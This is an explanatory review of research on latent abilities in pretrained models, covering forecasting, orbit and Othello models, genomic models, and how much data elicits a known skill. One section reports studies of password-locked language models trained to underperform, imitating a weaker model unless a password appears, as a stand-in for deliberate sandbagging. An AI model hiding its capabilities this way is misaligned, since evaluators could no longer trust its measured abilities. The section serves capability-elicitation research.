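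A separate experiment on CALF does compare pretrained weights with random ones, on eight datasets and two measures of error. Of four versions, a random GPT-2 with all its weights trained came first 8 times, and the pretrained one with LoRA adapters came first 3 times. Tan and colleagues concluded that language pretraining was unnecessary. When these two versions are compared directly, however, the random one won only 9 of the 16 comparisons, and it had far more trainable weights. When the language model stayed frozen without adapters, the pretrained weights won 14 of 16, though never by more than about 3 per cent. This is close to what Rothermel and colleagues found on images: pretrained features beat random ones while the body is frozen, but most of the advantage disappears when a fresh network can learn its own features.

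Tan and colleagues also trained on only 10 per cent of each dataset, which comes closer to the test for latent ability. Removing the language model from CALF lowered the error in 12 of 14 cases. The results for Time-LLM were about even, but on two datasets of electrical transformer temperatures and loads, keeping the language model lowered the error with scarce data and raised it with the full set. On one of these, the squared error with a tenth of the data was 0.371 with the language model and 0.407 without it. With all the data, it was 0.360 with the language model and 0.345 without it. A latent ability could produce this pattern, but so could many other things. Tan and colleagues took the scarce-data scores for Time-LLM from its developers' paper rather than a new run, and their 10 per cent tests did not include a language model with random weights for comparison.

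*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) answers this criticism by arguing that the earlier tests were too small. Qiu's group built forecasters on the whole of GPT-2, trained them on 55 datasets together, and tested them on ten of these and seven new ones. With GPT-2 frozen, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17. This was a weak comparison, because the frozen random model also did worse than no language model on all 17. The pretrained model beat both the random model and the version without a language model on six of the ten datasets used in training and six of the seven new ones.

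When GPT-2 was fine-tuned, pretrained weights beat random ones on 12 of the 17 datasets. Coin tosses would give a result at least that good about 7 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues make a reasonable case that pretraining helps forecasting models on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the benefit is again much more consistent when the model's body is frozen.

### Does a fresh forecaster catch up?

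In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of T5, a family of language models from Google, as it trained on increasing amounts of time-series data. They used three sizes, from 60 million to 770 million weights, and three seeds. The fresh models levelled off while the pretrained ones kept improving. No amount of data in the experiment brought the fresh models to the lowest losses the pretrained models reached, so there is no finite data multiplier at those losses. In earlier experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, by contrast, the gap between English-pretrained and fresh models mostly closed as the amount of Python grew.

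The fresh models may not have reached their limit. The larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, which Riachi and colleagues attribute to larger models needing more training. A badly chosen learning rate could have the same effect. Each curve also follows a model through one long run, so the point at a million tokens comes from a model partway through training, not from one trained on a million tokens for as long as it needs. If a fresh model could have learned more from repeated passes over the same data, the curves overstate how much data it requires.

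Better language ability did not mean better transfer. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, is better at language tasks but did worse than a randomly initialised model for the first 6 million tokens of time-series data. With two of the three ways of encoding the numbers, even ordinary pretrained T5 started with a higher loss than a random model, but its loss was lower within a million tokens, so scores from before fine-tuning would have been misleading.

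Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, got a different result with Qwen3-0.6B, a newer language model. The pretrained version learned much faster at first, but the randomly initialised version had reached a similar error by step 4,096. To reach a given error when forecasting one step ahead, a randomly initialised model with all its weights trained needed 6.8 times as many steps as the fully fine-tuned pretrained model. It needed 5.2 times as many as the pretrained model with only LoRA adapters in its attention layers, and 2.3 times as many as the pretrained model with only new input and output layers.

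The paper's main text describes these factors as ratios of training steps, so they are not data multipliers, although its appendix defines effective transfer as a difference in the amount of data. The paper lists only one seed. The early advantage also depended on the task. At training step 128, LoRA had a one-step-ahead forecast error of 20.1 on the pretrained model and 154.5 on the random one. For 64-step forecasts, the errors were 137 and 171, and there was no difference when only the input and output layers were trained. ARIMA, a standard statistical method with no neural network, had a one-step-ahead error of 11.9.

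Roger and colleagues also looked for signs of forecasting ability before any fine-tuning. They ran passages of Wikipedia through the frozen model and learned one weighted sum of its features that turned each passage into a curve resembling some real time series. The curves from 1,920 passages matched 686 different series, but with random weights they matched only 54. To forecast a real series, they found the text curve most like its first half and used that curve's second half as the prediction. The average squared error was 16 per cent lower than that of repeating the last value, but the text curve was more accurate in only 37 per cent of cases.

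The authors take this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly aligns structure already present in the model. The comparison with random weights does suggest that language models contain patterns of rise and fall that a forecaster could use. These patterns are reusable, since the model in this experiment never processed the series it was supposed to forecast.

### Beyond forecasting

The largest recent gap comes from Bektursun, who also tested the frozen Gemma layers on recalling which items in a list belonged together. The Gemma layers had an error per bit of 0.05, where guessing gives 0.5. A small transformer with 6.4 million weights, trained from scratch, had an error of 0.44, but Bektursun tried only two learning rates and two seeds for it. Zhong and Andreas's random network learned to look up values in a list perfectly with only its input and output layers trained, so the failure of a fully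 trained transformer on a similar task suggests that it needed better training. The small transformer matched or beat Gemma on copying and some other tasks.

Researchers have also continued to use identical settings for both models. *DecisionLLM* (2026) compares a pretrained language model with a randomly initialised one at finding a way through a maze. The pretrained model earned higher rewards, which the paper attributes to pattern recognition learned from text. But both models were trained with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Given the dispute over GPT-2, it is unclear whether the pretrained model did better because it had useful knowledge or because the settings happened to suit pretrained weights.

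*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) tested GPT-2 on images again. On the test images of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the pretrained model scored 2.4 points higher than one trained from scratch. As a control, the researchers assigned the training labels at random. The pretrained model still fitted them much better than the one trained from scratch, which almost failed to learn them. Random labels contain no regularity that GPT-2 could have learned from text, so this advantage must have come from weights that were easier to train. The same advantage could account for some or all of the gain on real labels.

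## What have models of orbits, games, genomes and time series shown?

GPT-2 trained on text about almost every subject, so it is hard to say what it could not have learned. A model trained only on planetary positions or the moves of a board game is easier to reason about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models of both kinds, gave them new outputs and examined what the models learned from a small number of examples. Their experiments resemble the chess-and-addition test in design, but the new tasks are much closer to the ones the models were first trained on.

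### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned the positions of these bodies into long sequences. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

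Accurate predictions like these don't require any notion of force. In the 17th century Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the star and the planet:

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned something like Newton's law, it might already compute forces internally, and a few labelled examples should be enough to connect them to a new output.

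Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits. Even with the best of the learning rates they tried, the model predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. For comparison they built an *oracle*, a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied from the two most similar labelled points. The oracle predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner with the right variables.

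They then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of a single law.

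The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a search through many possible formulas may return a different one for each sample just because the errors differ. The oracle shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but it doesn't show how the search behaves on inaccurate ones.

The oracle also had an unfair advantage in this second experiment because it received the planets' masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star, so the transformer could hardly infer a planet's mass from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. The experiment on our own solar system is more convincing because they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the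 problem. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions carry information about their masses, and the search again found a wrong formula.

These results are fairly good evidence that the force was not latent in this model, at least not in a form that fine-tuning could easily connect to an output. They don't show whether learning about orbits helped the model predict forces, because Vafa and colleagues compared its predictions with the oracle's, not with those of a fresh transformer trained on the same labels. A fresh model might have done much worse, which would mean the pretrained one had reusable features.

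There is also no proper positive control, and the closest substitute failed. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining forces. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, but most of their predictions were poor. The comparison is rough because the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces and because prompting differs from fine-tuning. But the result suggests that a model can have the relevant law and fail to apply it to this kind of task.

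### Does the model generalise from the right variables?

The force experiments test one quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also propose a more general method, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the examples. The probe measures whether a model prefers generalisations based on the true state of the system.

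In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. The model receives only the list of moves, and different lists can lead to the same board. The probe works as follows:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the label that the model predicts for other lists of moves.
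4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

There is no right answer for a board that did not appear in the examples, but a model that generalises from the board should give the same answer to any two lists that lead to the same board. *Respecting state* measures how consistently it does so. *Distinguishing state* measures how readily it gives different answers, across the 100 tasks, to lists that lead to different boards. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

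Neither measure means much by itself. A model that always answers 1 scores perfectly on respecting state but zero on distinguishing states, while a model that answers at random for each list does the opposite. The two measures add up to about 1 for both models, as they do for any model whose answers are unrelated to the state, and to 2 for a perfect model. The sum is therefore a convenient summary, although Vafa and colleagues do not use it.

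They ran the probe on five types of network: the transformer, two older designs that process a sequence one step at a time (RNN and LSTM), and two newer designs that work similarly (Mamba and Mamba-2). They compared pretrained networks with ones that learned the same small tasks from random weights. They also used a much simpler game, the *lattice*, in which a piece moves left or right or stays put on a line of five positions. Each cell in the table gives respecting state plus distinguishing state.

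| Network | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 + 0.742 = 1.010 | 0.483 + 0.677 = 1.160 | 0.708 + 0.843 = 1.551 | 0.703 + 0.624 = 1.327 |
| RNN | 0.346 + 0.749 = 1.095 | 0.574 + 0.803 = 1.377 | 0.228 + 0.990 = 1.218 | 0.632 + 0.797 = 1.429 |
| LSTM | 0.456 + 0.718 = 1.174 | 0.782 + 0.921 = 1.703 | 0.438 + 0.681 = 1.119 | 0.563 + 0.610 = 1.173 |
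| Mamba | 0.260 + 0.771 = 1.031 | 0.571 + 0.866 = 1.437 | 0.303 + 0.929 = 1.232 | 0.682 + 0.728 = 1.410 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 + 0.785 = 1.029 | 0.617 + 0.864 = 1.481 | 0.468 + 0.896 = 1.364 | 0.653 + 0.694 = 1.347 |

On the lattice, pretraining raised the sum of the two scores for every network, but least for the transformer. On Othello, it helped the RNN and Mamba, made little difference to the LSTM and Mamba-2, and made the transformer worse. The pretrained transformer scored about the same as the untrained one on respecting state (0.703 against 0.708) but much lower on distinguishing states (0.624 against 0.843).

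Giving the pretrained transformer 500 examples instead of 100 did not close this gap. Its sum rose to 1.431, still below what the untrained one reached with 100. The data multiplier is therefore below 0.2, so pretraining was a handicap by this measure. However, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 steps with both 100 and 500 examples, and more steps might have helped with the larger set. They ran the untrained networks only on 100 examples, so the two can be compared at only that number.

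A transformer with random weights is probably not very sensitive to the order of its inputs, which may be the only reason the untrained one did well. In the opening of Othello, playing the same moves in a different order often leads to the same board, so a model that ignored order would appear to generalise from the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks pretrained on Othello generalise from the set of legal next moves, which many different boards can share. The evidence is that the pretrained transformer distinguished boards with different legal moves (0.625) better than boards with the same legal moves (0.458). When they fine-tuned a pretrained network to reconstruct the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but still had the correct legal moves. Predicting Othello moves requires only knowing which moves are legal, and the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9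 per cent of the time.

### When the same networks transfer well

An appendix to the paper gives quite a different impression. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three more natural questions about the board, and pretraining helped on all of them. The accuracies for the transformer, in per cent, were:

| Question | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more tiles? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
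| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Does black have more tiles along the edges? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

The other four types of network also did better with pretraining on every question, so pretraining helped in all 15 comparisons. The pretrained transformer did worse than an untrained one on the probe, but it made less than a fifth as many errors when it had to say which colour was ahead.

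The two results are compatible because fitting random labels requires a network to distinguish every board from every other, while an approximate representation of the board is usually enough to judge who has more tiles. The pretrained transformer seems to have such a representation. Counting tiles is also similar to calculating material balance in chess, which AlphaZero's features came to represent during training. It is unclear whether the network already compared the two colours or only tracked the board and learned the comparison from the new examples. A data multiplier might help to decide, but Vafa and colleagues report one score per network and not the learning curve needed to calculate it.

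They also report that networks with better probe results transferred better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and the score. They summarise the probe by dividing the result for respecting state by one minus the result for distinguishing state, and calculate the correlations across ten networks, including the untrained ones. But they omit the signs of the correlations. Calculated from their tables, the correlation with accuracy is negative for all three questions, so networks with a higher ratio tended to transfer worse. A tester should therefore not take a poor probe result as a prediction that pretraining won't help with a particular task.

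### Was the encoding of positions to blame?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the way Vafa and colleagues presented the positions contributed to the model's failure to learn forces. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own set of features, which started out random. It therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001.

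Liu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict each bin's coordinate from its features in the published model. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. They argue that a network needs an accurate map of space to work out distances, and needs distances to work out gravity. The argument is incomplete because they examined only the input layer. The model predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have recovered the fine detail. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might exist in a nonlinear form, but point out that other settings can produce a good linear map.

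Using fewer bins helped. In a simplified experiment with sine waves, the amount of data had to grow slightly faster than the number of bins to keep the map equally good. According to the fitted formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data.

They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, without bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the input positions during training largely prevented this. The amount of history the model received turned out to matter most for what it represented:

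| Positions in the input | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two positions were too few for that but enough for Newton's method, because the current position and the one before it determine the next. The networks with more history predicted orbits more accurately over many steps but represented force less precisely.

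This is good evidence that what a model represents depends on details of its design, but it does not directly answer the fine-tuning experiments. Liu and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the internal features instead of training a new output on a few examples. They also made the problem easier by giving the sun the same mass in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

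With so short a history, the force is also hard to avoid. For small time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and when the masses are fixed, the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that holds two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore has nearly everything a linear formula needs to produce the force. A new head could probably extract it, so the ability would count as latent, but it would be a small step from the original task. For the original model of Vafa and colleagues, the same relation makes the failure more interesting. Its predictions were accurate enough to imply the accelerations fairly well, yet fine-tuning on a few labels did not find them.

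### Time series: pretrained features against random ones

Vafa and colleagues built their own models to know exactly what had gone into them. Most other comparisons test models released by others on practical tasks in the same field. For time series, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested seven released models on datasets for classifying multichannel recordings. They froze each model's body, trained four kinds of classifier on its features, and did the same with five randomly initialised copies of the model.

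This gave 183 comparisons, each between a pretrained model and its random copies on one dataset. The pretrained model did better in 127, tied in 3 and did worse in 53. The average gain from pretraining was 2.58 percentage points, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.43 to 5.19. The average gain was about 2.8 points with nonlinear classifiers and 2.3 with linear ones, so weak heads alone do not explain why pretraining helped so little.

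Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim ran a separate significance test for each model, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. Only NuTime still had a significant advantage. They warn that this does not make the other six models equivalent to their random copies. For MOMENT-Base, one of the six, the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 4.7, so a useful benefit remains possible. All seven averages favoured pretraining, and a test on all 183 comparisons together was highly significant, though it included the same datasets repeatedly for different models. Pretraining probably does usually give a small advantage here, but about 26 datasets are too few to measure it reliably for a single model.

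Methods without any pretraining did better still on average. On the 24 datasets that every method could handle, ROCKET had the highest average score, 75.4 per cent, and the best pretrained model, Mantis, scored 73.1. ROCKET passes the series through a large number of random filters and trains a simple classifier on the results. The comparison is a little unfair to the pretrained models, because their scores are averages over four classifiers, some of which may have suited them badly. Mantis also ranked above one of the three specialised methods when ranks were compared on each dataset. Still, a tester who saw only that a pretrained model reached 73 per cent with a simple head might think that pretraining had given it a lot of relevant knowledge, when random filters can do as well or better.

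### Why DNA models gain so little

Like language models, DNA models split a sequence, here of the letters A, C, G and T, into tokens and learn to predict missing ones. Xu and colleagues had already found that simple supervised models could match them. *Genomic Foundationless Models* (Vishniakov, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of pretraining more directly by comparing seven DNA models with copies that had random initial weights, on 52 tasks. The random copies did surprisingly well, and the gains from pretraining were modest.

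The gains also depended on how the model splits DNA into tokens. Models that read one letter at a time often matched or beat larger pretrained models that use longer tokens, while models with learned tokens of varying length appeared to benefit from pretraining. A model trained from scratch with the same tokens as the pretrained one may therefore be too weak a comparison, because different tokens could make up for the missing pretraining.

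A similar result comes from scGPT, a model pretrained on gene activity in single cells. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* fine-tuned both scGPT and a randomly initialised copy to predict how that activity changes when researchers alter a gene. Across three datasets, with ten training runs per dataset, the two models' average scores differed by 0.004, a difference far from significant.

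Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, offer the explanation that DNA may be too unpredictable for a model to learn much by guessing missing pieces. They trained five models on English text and ten on plant DNA, all with the same design, amount of data and number of possible tokens (4,096). On average, the text models were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among fewer than 4 equally likely tokens. For DNA, the equivalent number was about 500 with learned tokens and more than 2,000 with fixed six-letter ones.

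Rochkoulets and colleagues also found that DNA models trained on identical data, in the same order, agreed less with each other than text models did. For example, they listed each token's ten nearest neighbours in two models. Of all the neighbours on the two lists, an average of 54 per cent appeared on both for text models, and about 40 per cent for DNA models. A tester's result for one released DNA model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way. But they did not test any of the models on practical tasks, so the link between unpredictable data and poor transfer is still only plausible.

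The gains that do appear may also arise because the fresh model starts from an unnecessarily bad position. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work by Amos and colleagues, who first pretrained transformers on the task's own unlabelled inputs. This substantially narrowed the gap between ordinary transformers and more complex designs on a benchmark of long sequences. A tester could add a model pretrained this way to the comparison. If it matches the one pretrained on a huge collection of genomes, the advantage did not depend on anything that could be learned only from that collection.

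### What ten examples reveal

A latent ability should show up with very few labels. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, including with few examples, by training a linear classifier on their frozen features. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification. The average was 0.488 with the full training data, 0.253 in the 10-shot setting and 0.106 in the 1-shot setting.

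The drop is not strong evidence against latent abilities, because a linear head on hundreds of features may need more than ten examples to find the right combination, even if it exists. The differences between tasks are more informative. With the smallest training sets, models kept 39 per cent of their full score at recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. On several other kinds of task, including DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA), they fell almost to the level of guessing.

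Ledneva and colleagues attribute the better results to simple properties spread across the whole sequence, such as the share of the letters G and C. Random features may well preserve these properties too. *GENEB* mainly compares pretrained models with each other, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of this early success came from pretraining.

The ranking of the models also changed with the amount of training data. In 8 of the 13 groups of tasks, the best model in the 10-shot setting was not the best with full data. For instance, in telling coding from non-coding DNA, a model with 86 million weights scored 0.748 in the 10-shot setting and one with 3 billion weights scored 0.694, but the larger model was slightly better with full data. Someone looking for latent abilities would want the scores from small training sets, because a leaderboard based on full data could lead them to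 choose the wrong model.

### When pretraining clearly helps

Pretraining helps much more when the original task resembles the new one. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Improves Prediction of Genomic Datasets Across Species*, took models trained to predict laboratory measurements, such as gene activity, from human DNA and fine-tuned them on measurements from other species and tissues. The pretrained models were significantly more accurate than models trained from scratch and needed significantly less training time.

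Huang and colleagues' models probably did better than the disappointing DNA models because they had already learned to predict laboratory measurements from DNA, whereas most of the others had only learned to predict missing letters. *GENEB* offers some support for this explanation. Enformer, another model trained on laboratory measurements, came first in three groups of tasks about how cells control their genes, although it has only 252 million weights and some of its rivals have billions. This kind of transfer is useful but unsurprising, because the new task is largely the old one with a different species or tissue.

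Pretraining on ordinary images also helps with microscope images, even though the two are less alike. Graemer and Di Caprio found that a small pretrained network scored 90.0 per cent at classifying cells, while a much larger one trained from scratch scored 88.0. General visual features are enough to explain a gain of this size, so it isn't evidence that the pretrained networks could already tell cell types apart.

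### How far from the training domain?

In nearly all these experiments, the new task changes the output but keeps the original kind of input, such as orbits, Othello moves or DNA. The addition test departs further from training, because it gives the numbers in the chess model's counters a new meaning and requires an answer unrelated to chess. The studies of a frozen GPT-2 also left the original domain, but they started from a model of general text. Other researchers have done the reverse, training models on non-language data before language.

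Even a small mismatch between a model's pretraining data and its task can greatly reduce performance. In *GENEB*, a DNA model pretrained on microbes did worse than two similar models pretrained on a wider range of species. The average difference was 0.084 overall but 0.222 on splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene. Splice sites are much rarer in microbes than in animals and plants, so for this task the microbial model is close to a control pretrained on unrelated data. The larger gap therefore suggests that the other models had learned something specific about splicing from their data. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, so other differences in their training could also have contributed.

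Results from nearby tasks can't settle whether a chess model would learn addition quickly, but they do affect how plausible it is. A model that predicted orbits almost perfectly still did not make forces easy to extract, even though forces are directly relevant to orbits. Addition is less relevant to chess than force is to orbits, so a large advantage on sums would be more surprising, and a tester would need to rule out ordinary explanations more carefully. The pretrained Othello networks did best on questions about quantities that a player might care about. This suggests testing a chess model first on adding up the values of the pieces, which is the closest equivalent, rather than the numbers in its move counters.

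## How little data brings out a capability known to be present?

A tester who sees a chess network learn addition quickly has no independent way to check whether it could already add. Some researchers have therefore built models whose abilities they know in advance, either hiding an ability in a model or keeping it out. They then measure how much training the model needs before it performs well.

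### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 7 billion weights to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the question. When the password was missing, the models learned to imitate the answers of a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B (1 billion weights). Most of the training examples with weak answers included a wrong password, so the models had to learn the particular sentence rather than react to any odd text.

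A model locked in this way certainly has the ability, because the password brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned it without the password, using good answers to a few problems. The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. They took the answers from GPT-4 or reference solutions and repeated them many times during training.

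On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. The right choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, while a program may contain hundreds of tokens. The right choice among the 199 sums in the chess test carries at most 7.6 bits, so MMLU is a much better guide to the chess test than the coding task is.

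The weak models give a rough idea of what happens when the ability is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned them to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, about 380 for code and 1,250 for maths, but they were still weak. The locked models needed only one demonstration. That seems to be hundreds of times less data, but the weak models were also a seventh of the size, and nobody can say how much of the difference is due to that.

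Fine-tuning can also partly unlock a model even when the training data demonstrates nothing useful. To check for this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain was small compared with that from good demonstrations, so it doesn't undermine the main result.

### Unlocking one area unlocks others

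Recovery spread well beyond the tasks demonstrated. When the demonstrations covered only one category of maths problem, or one level of difficulty, the model did as well on the others as if it had seen demonstrations of them all. A model locked on both code and maths recovered both after demonstrations of only one. Recovery was less even across the subjects in MMLU. It also spread when each area had a different password, though those locks were weaker to begin with.

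Demonstrations of coding can hardly have taught the model competition maths, so the spread from coding to maths is better evidence of a latent ability than the small number of examples is. Donoway and colleagues give a simple formula for the improvement to expect without such spread. If a rule applies to a share π of the questions and learning it lowers the loss on them by Δ bits, the average loss falls by only π × Δ. A rule worth 2 bits on a tenth of the questions therefore lowers the average by 0.2 bits, and a larger fall means the model has also improved on questions the rule doesn't cover.

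A tester could train the chess network only on sums whose first number is below 50 and test it on the rest. The fresh network would need the same test, because a network that has just learned addition may also extend it to new numbers.

But this spread from one area to another may be due more to the password lock than to the abilities themselves. The password worked as a single switch between answering well and answering badly, so training that unlocked code unlocked maths too. Locking also spread: when Greenblatt and colleagues left one area out of the locking, the model still did badly there without the password, and demonstrations from that area unlocked it no faster. An ability that a chess network picked up by accident would have no such switch.

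### When the ability stays hidden

Mediocre demonstrations brought out only part of the ability. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older language model, the locked models did better than Llama but worse than they did with the password, and more demonstrations did not help. On the code-explanation task, even models trained on the reference answers did worse than they did with the password. This gap disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate. A learning curve that levels off early is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the rest of the ability, since the examples may be hard for it to imitate.

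Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. It did worse on maths because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never wrote a correct solution to reward. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study that also hid abilities behind passwords, found that only fine-tuning brought out the ability on one coding task.

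Greenblatt and colleagues added these locks by fine-tuning, and earlier work had found that more fine-tuning easily undoes such changes, so the locks may be shallow. To test deeper locks, they trained small transformers, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start. The task was to apply a chain of simple functions to a short list of digits. On this toy task, the deeper locks took two to four times as many demonstrations to overcome as locks added afterwards, a modest difference that still left the total small.

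Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the hidden abilities were unusually prominent, because they had trained the models to use those abilities when given the password. They think their results are less informative about abilities that stay hidden by accident than about ones that a model hides on purpose. If a chess network could do addition, that ability would be hidden by accident, so bringing it out would probably take more data than these experiments suggest.

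### Teaching the skill first

*Bits That Count* reports a cleaner comparison, which Donoway and colleagues summarise in their theory paper. The experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator sign, then measured how much information it took in from a related task. After that training, fine-tuning could elicit the ability to do the related task instead of having to teach it, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

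This comes closer to the ideal experiment than comparing a 7-billion-weight model with a 1-billion-weight one, because the main difference is whether the model has already learned the skill. However, the factor is a ratio of bits, which may differ from the ratio of examples because an example can carry many bits early in training and almost none later.

The two cases also differed in EDL, the generalisable information the model takes in from the labels. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell from the start if the skill was already present, because each further example added less, but rose at first if it was not. Donoway and colleagues report this pattern on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-weight TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science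 questions and following instructions.

A third difference was the point at which LoRA began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning. This happened once EDL passed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the ability was present, but only above 1 bit per weight when it was absent. For an adapter with 12,288 weights, that is about 120 to 1,200 bits if the ability is present and over 12,000 if it is absent. The adapter can hold the same amount of information in both cases, so these thresholds cannot simply mark the point at which it is full. Donoway and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

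Other experiments suggest that an ability can be present to different degrees. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how many bits of added program a model needs to reach a given score. The pretrained language model Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions. After the usual further training on instructions and similar data, making the program larger than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the scores.

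Randomly initialised models scored much lower than pretrained ones on these tasks, so pretraining had given Olmo3-7B much of what the tasks require. But before the later training, the model needed hundreds of times more information to reach its best score than it did afterwards, and that best score was lower. The ability could fairly be described as latent in the pretrained model or as partly taught by the later training.

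Results on small synthetic tasks also vary by degree. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), some models had learned a skill strongly relevant to the new task during pretraining, and others only a weakly relevant one. Models with a strongly relevant skill did well on a counting task even when fine-tuned with a small learning rate. Learning took longer when the fine-tuning examples contained misleading correlations. The same latent skill may therefore seem easy or hard to bring out, depending on the examples the tester chooses.

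### Why one example can be enough

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain these patterns. In the first, the learner can already apply several rules and must be trained to use the one the task requires. Suppose the chess network can add two numbers, subtract them, or report the larger. A single example that pairs 17 and 25 with the answer 42 is enough to identify addition. A badly chosen example may not distinguish between the rules. For instance, pairing 2 and 2 with 4 fits both addition and multiplication.

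If there are m equally likely rules, picking out the right one takes log₂ m bits, which is 2 bits for four rules and 10 bits for 1,024. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average. The paper claims that a label with little uncertainty of its own can still convey all the bits needed, but this is true only in lucky cases. If exactly one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" provides 10 bits, but the learner will nearly always see "no" and gain almost nothing. The 1-bit limit fits the password experiments, where one long answer was as effective as hundreds of multiple-choice letters.

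The second toy model describes teaching. A task consists of many separate concepts, and the learner can answer questions only about the ones it has met. If there are n equally common concepts, seeing all of them takes on average

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

random examples, or roughly n ln n when n is large. The secret code for the squares of the chessboard is a task of this kind. With random positions instead of 64 well-chosen ones, it takes about 304 to see the king on every square, even if all squares are equally likely.

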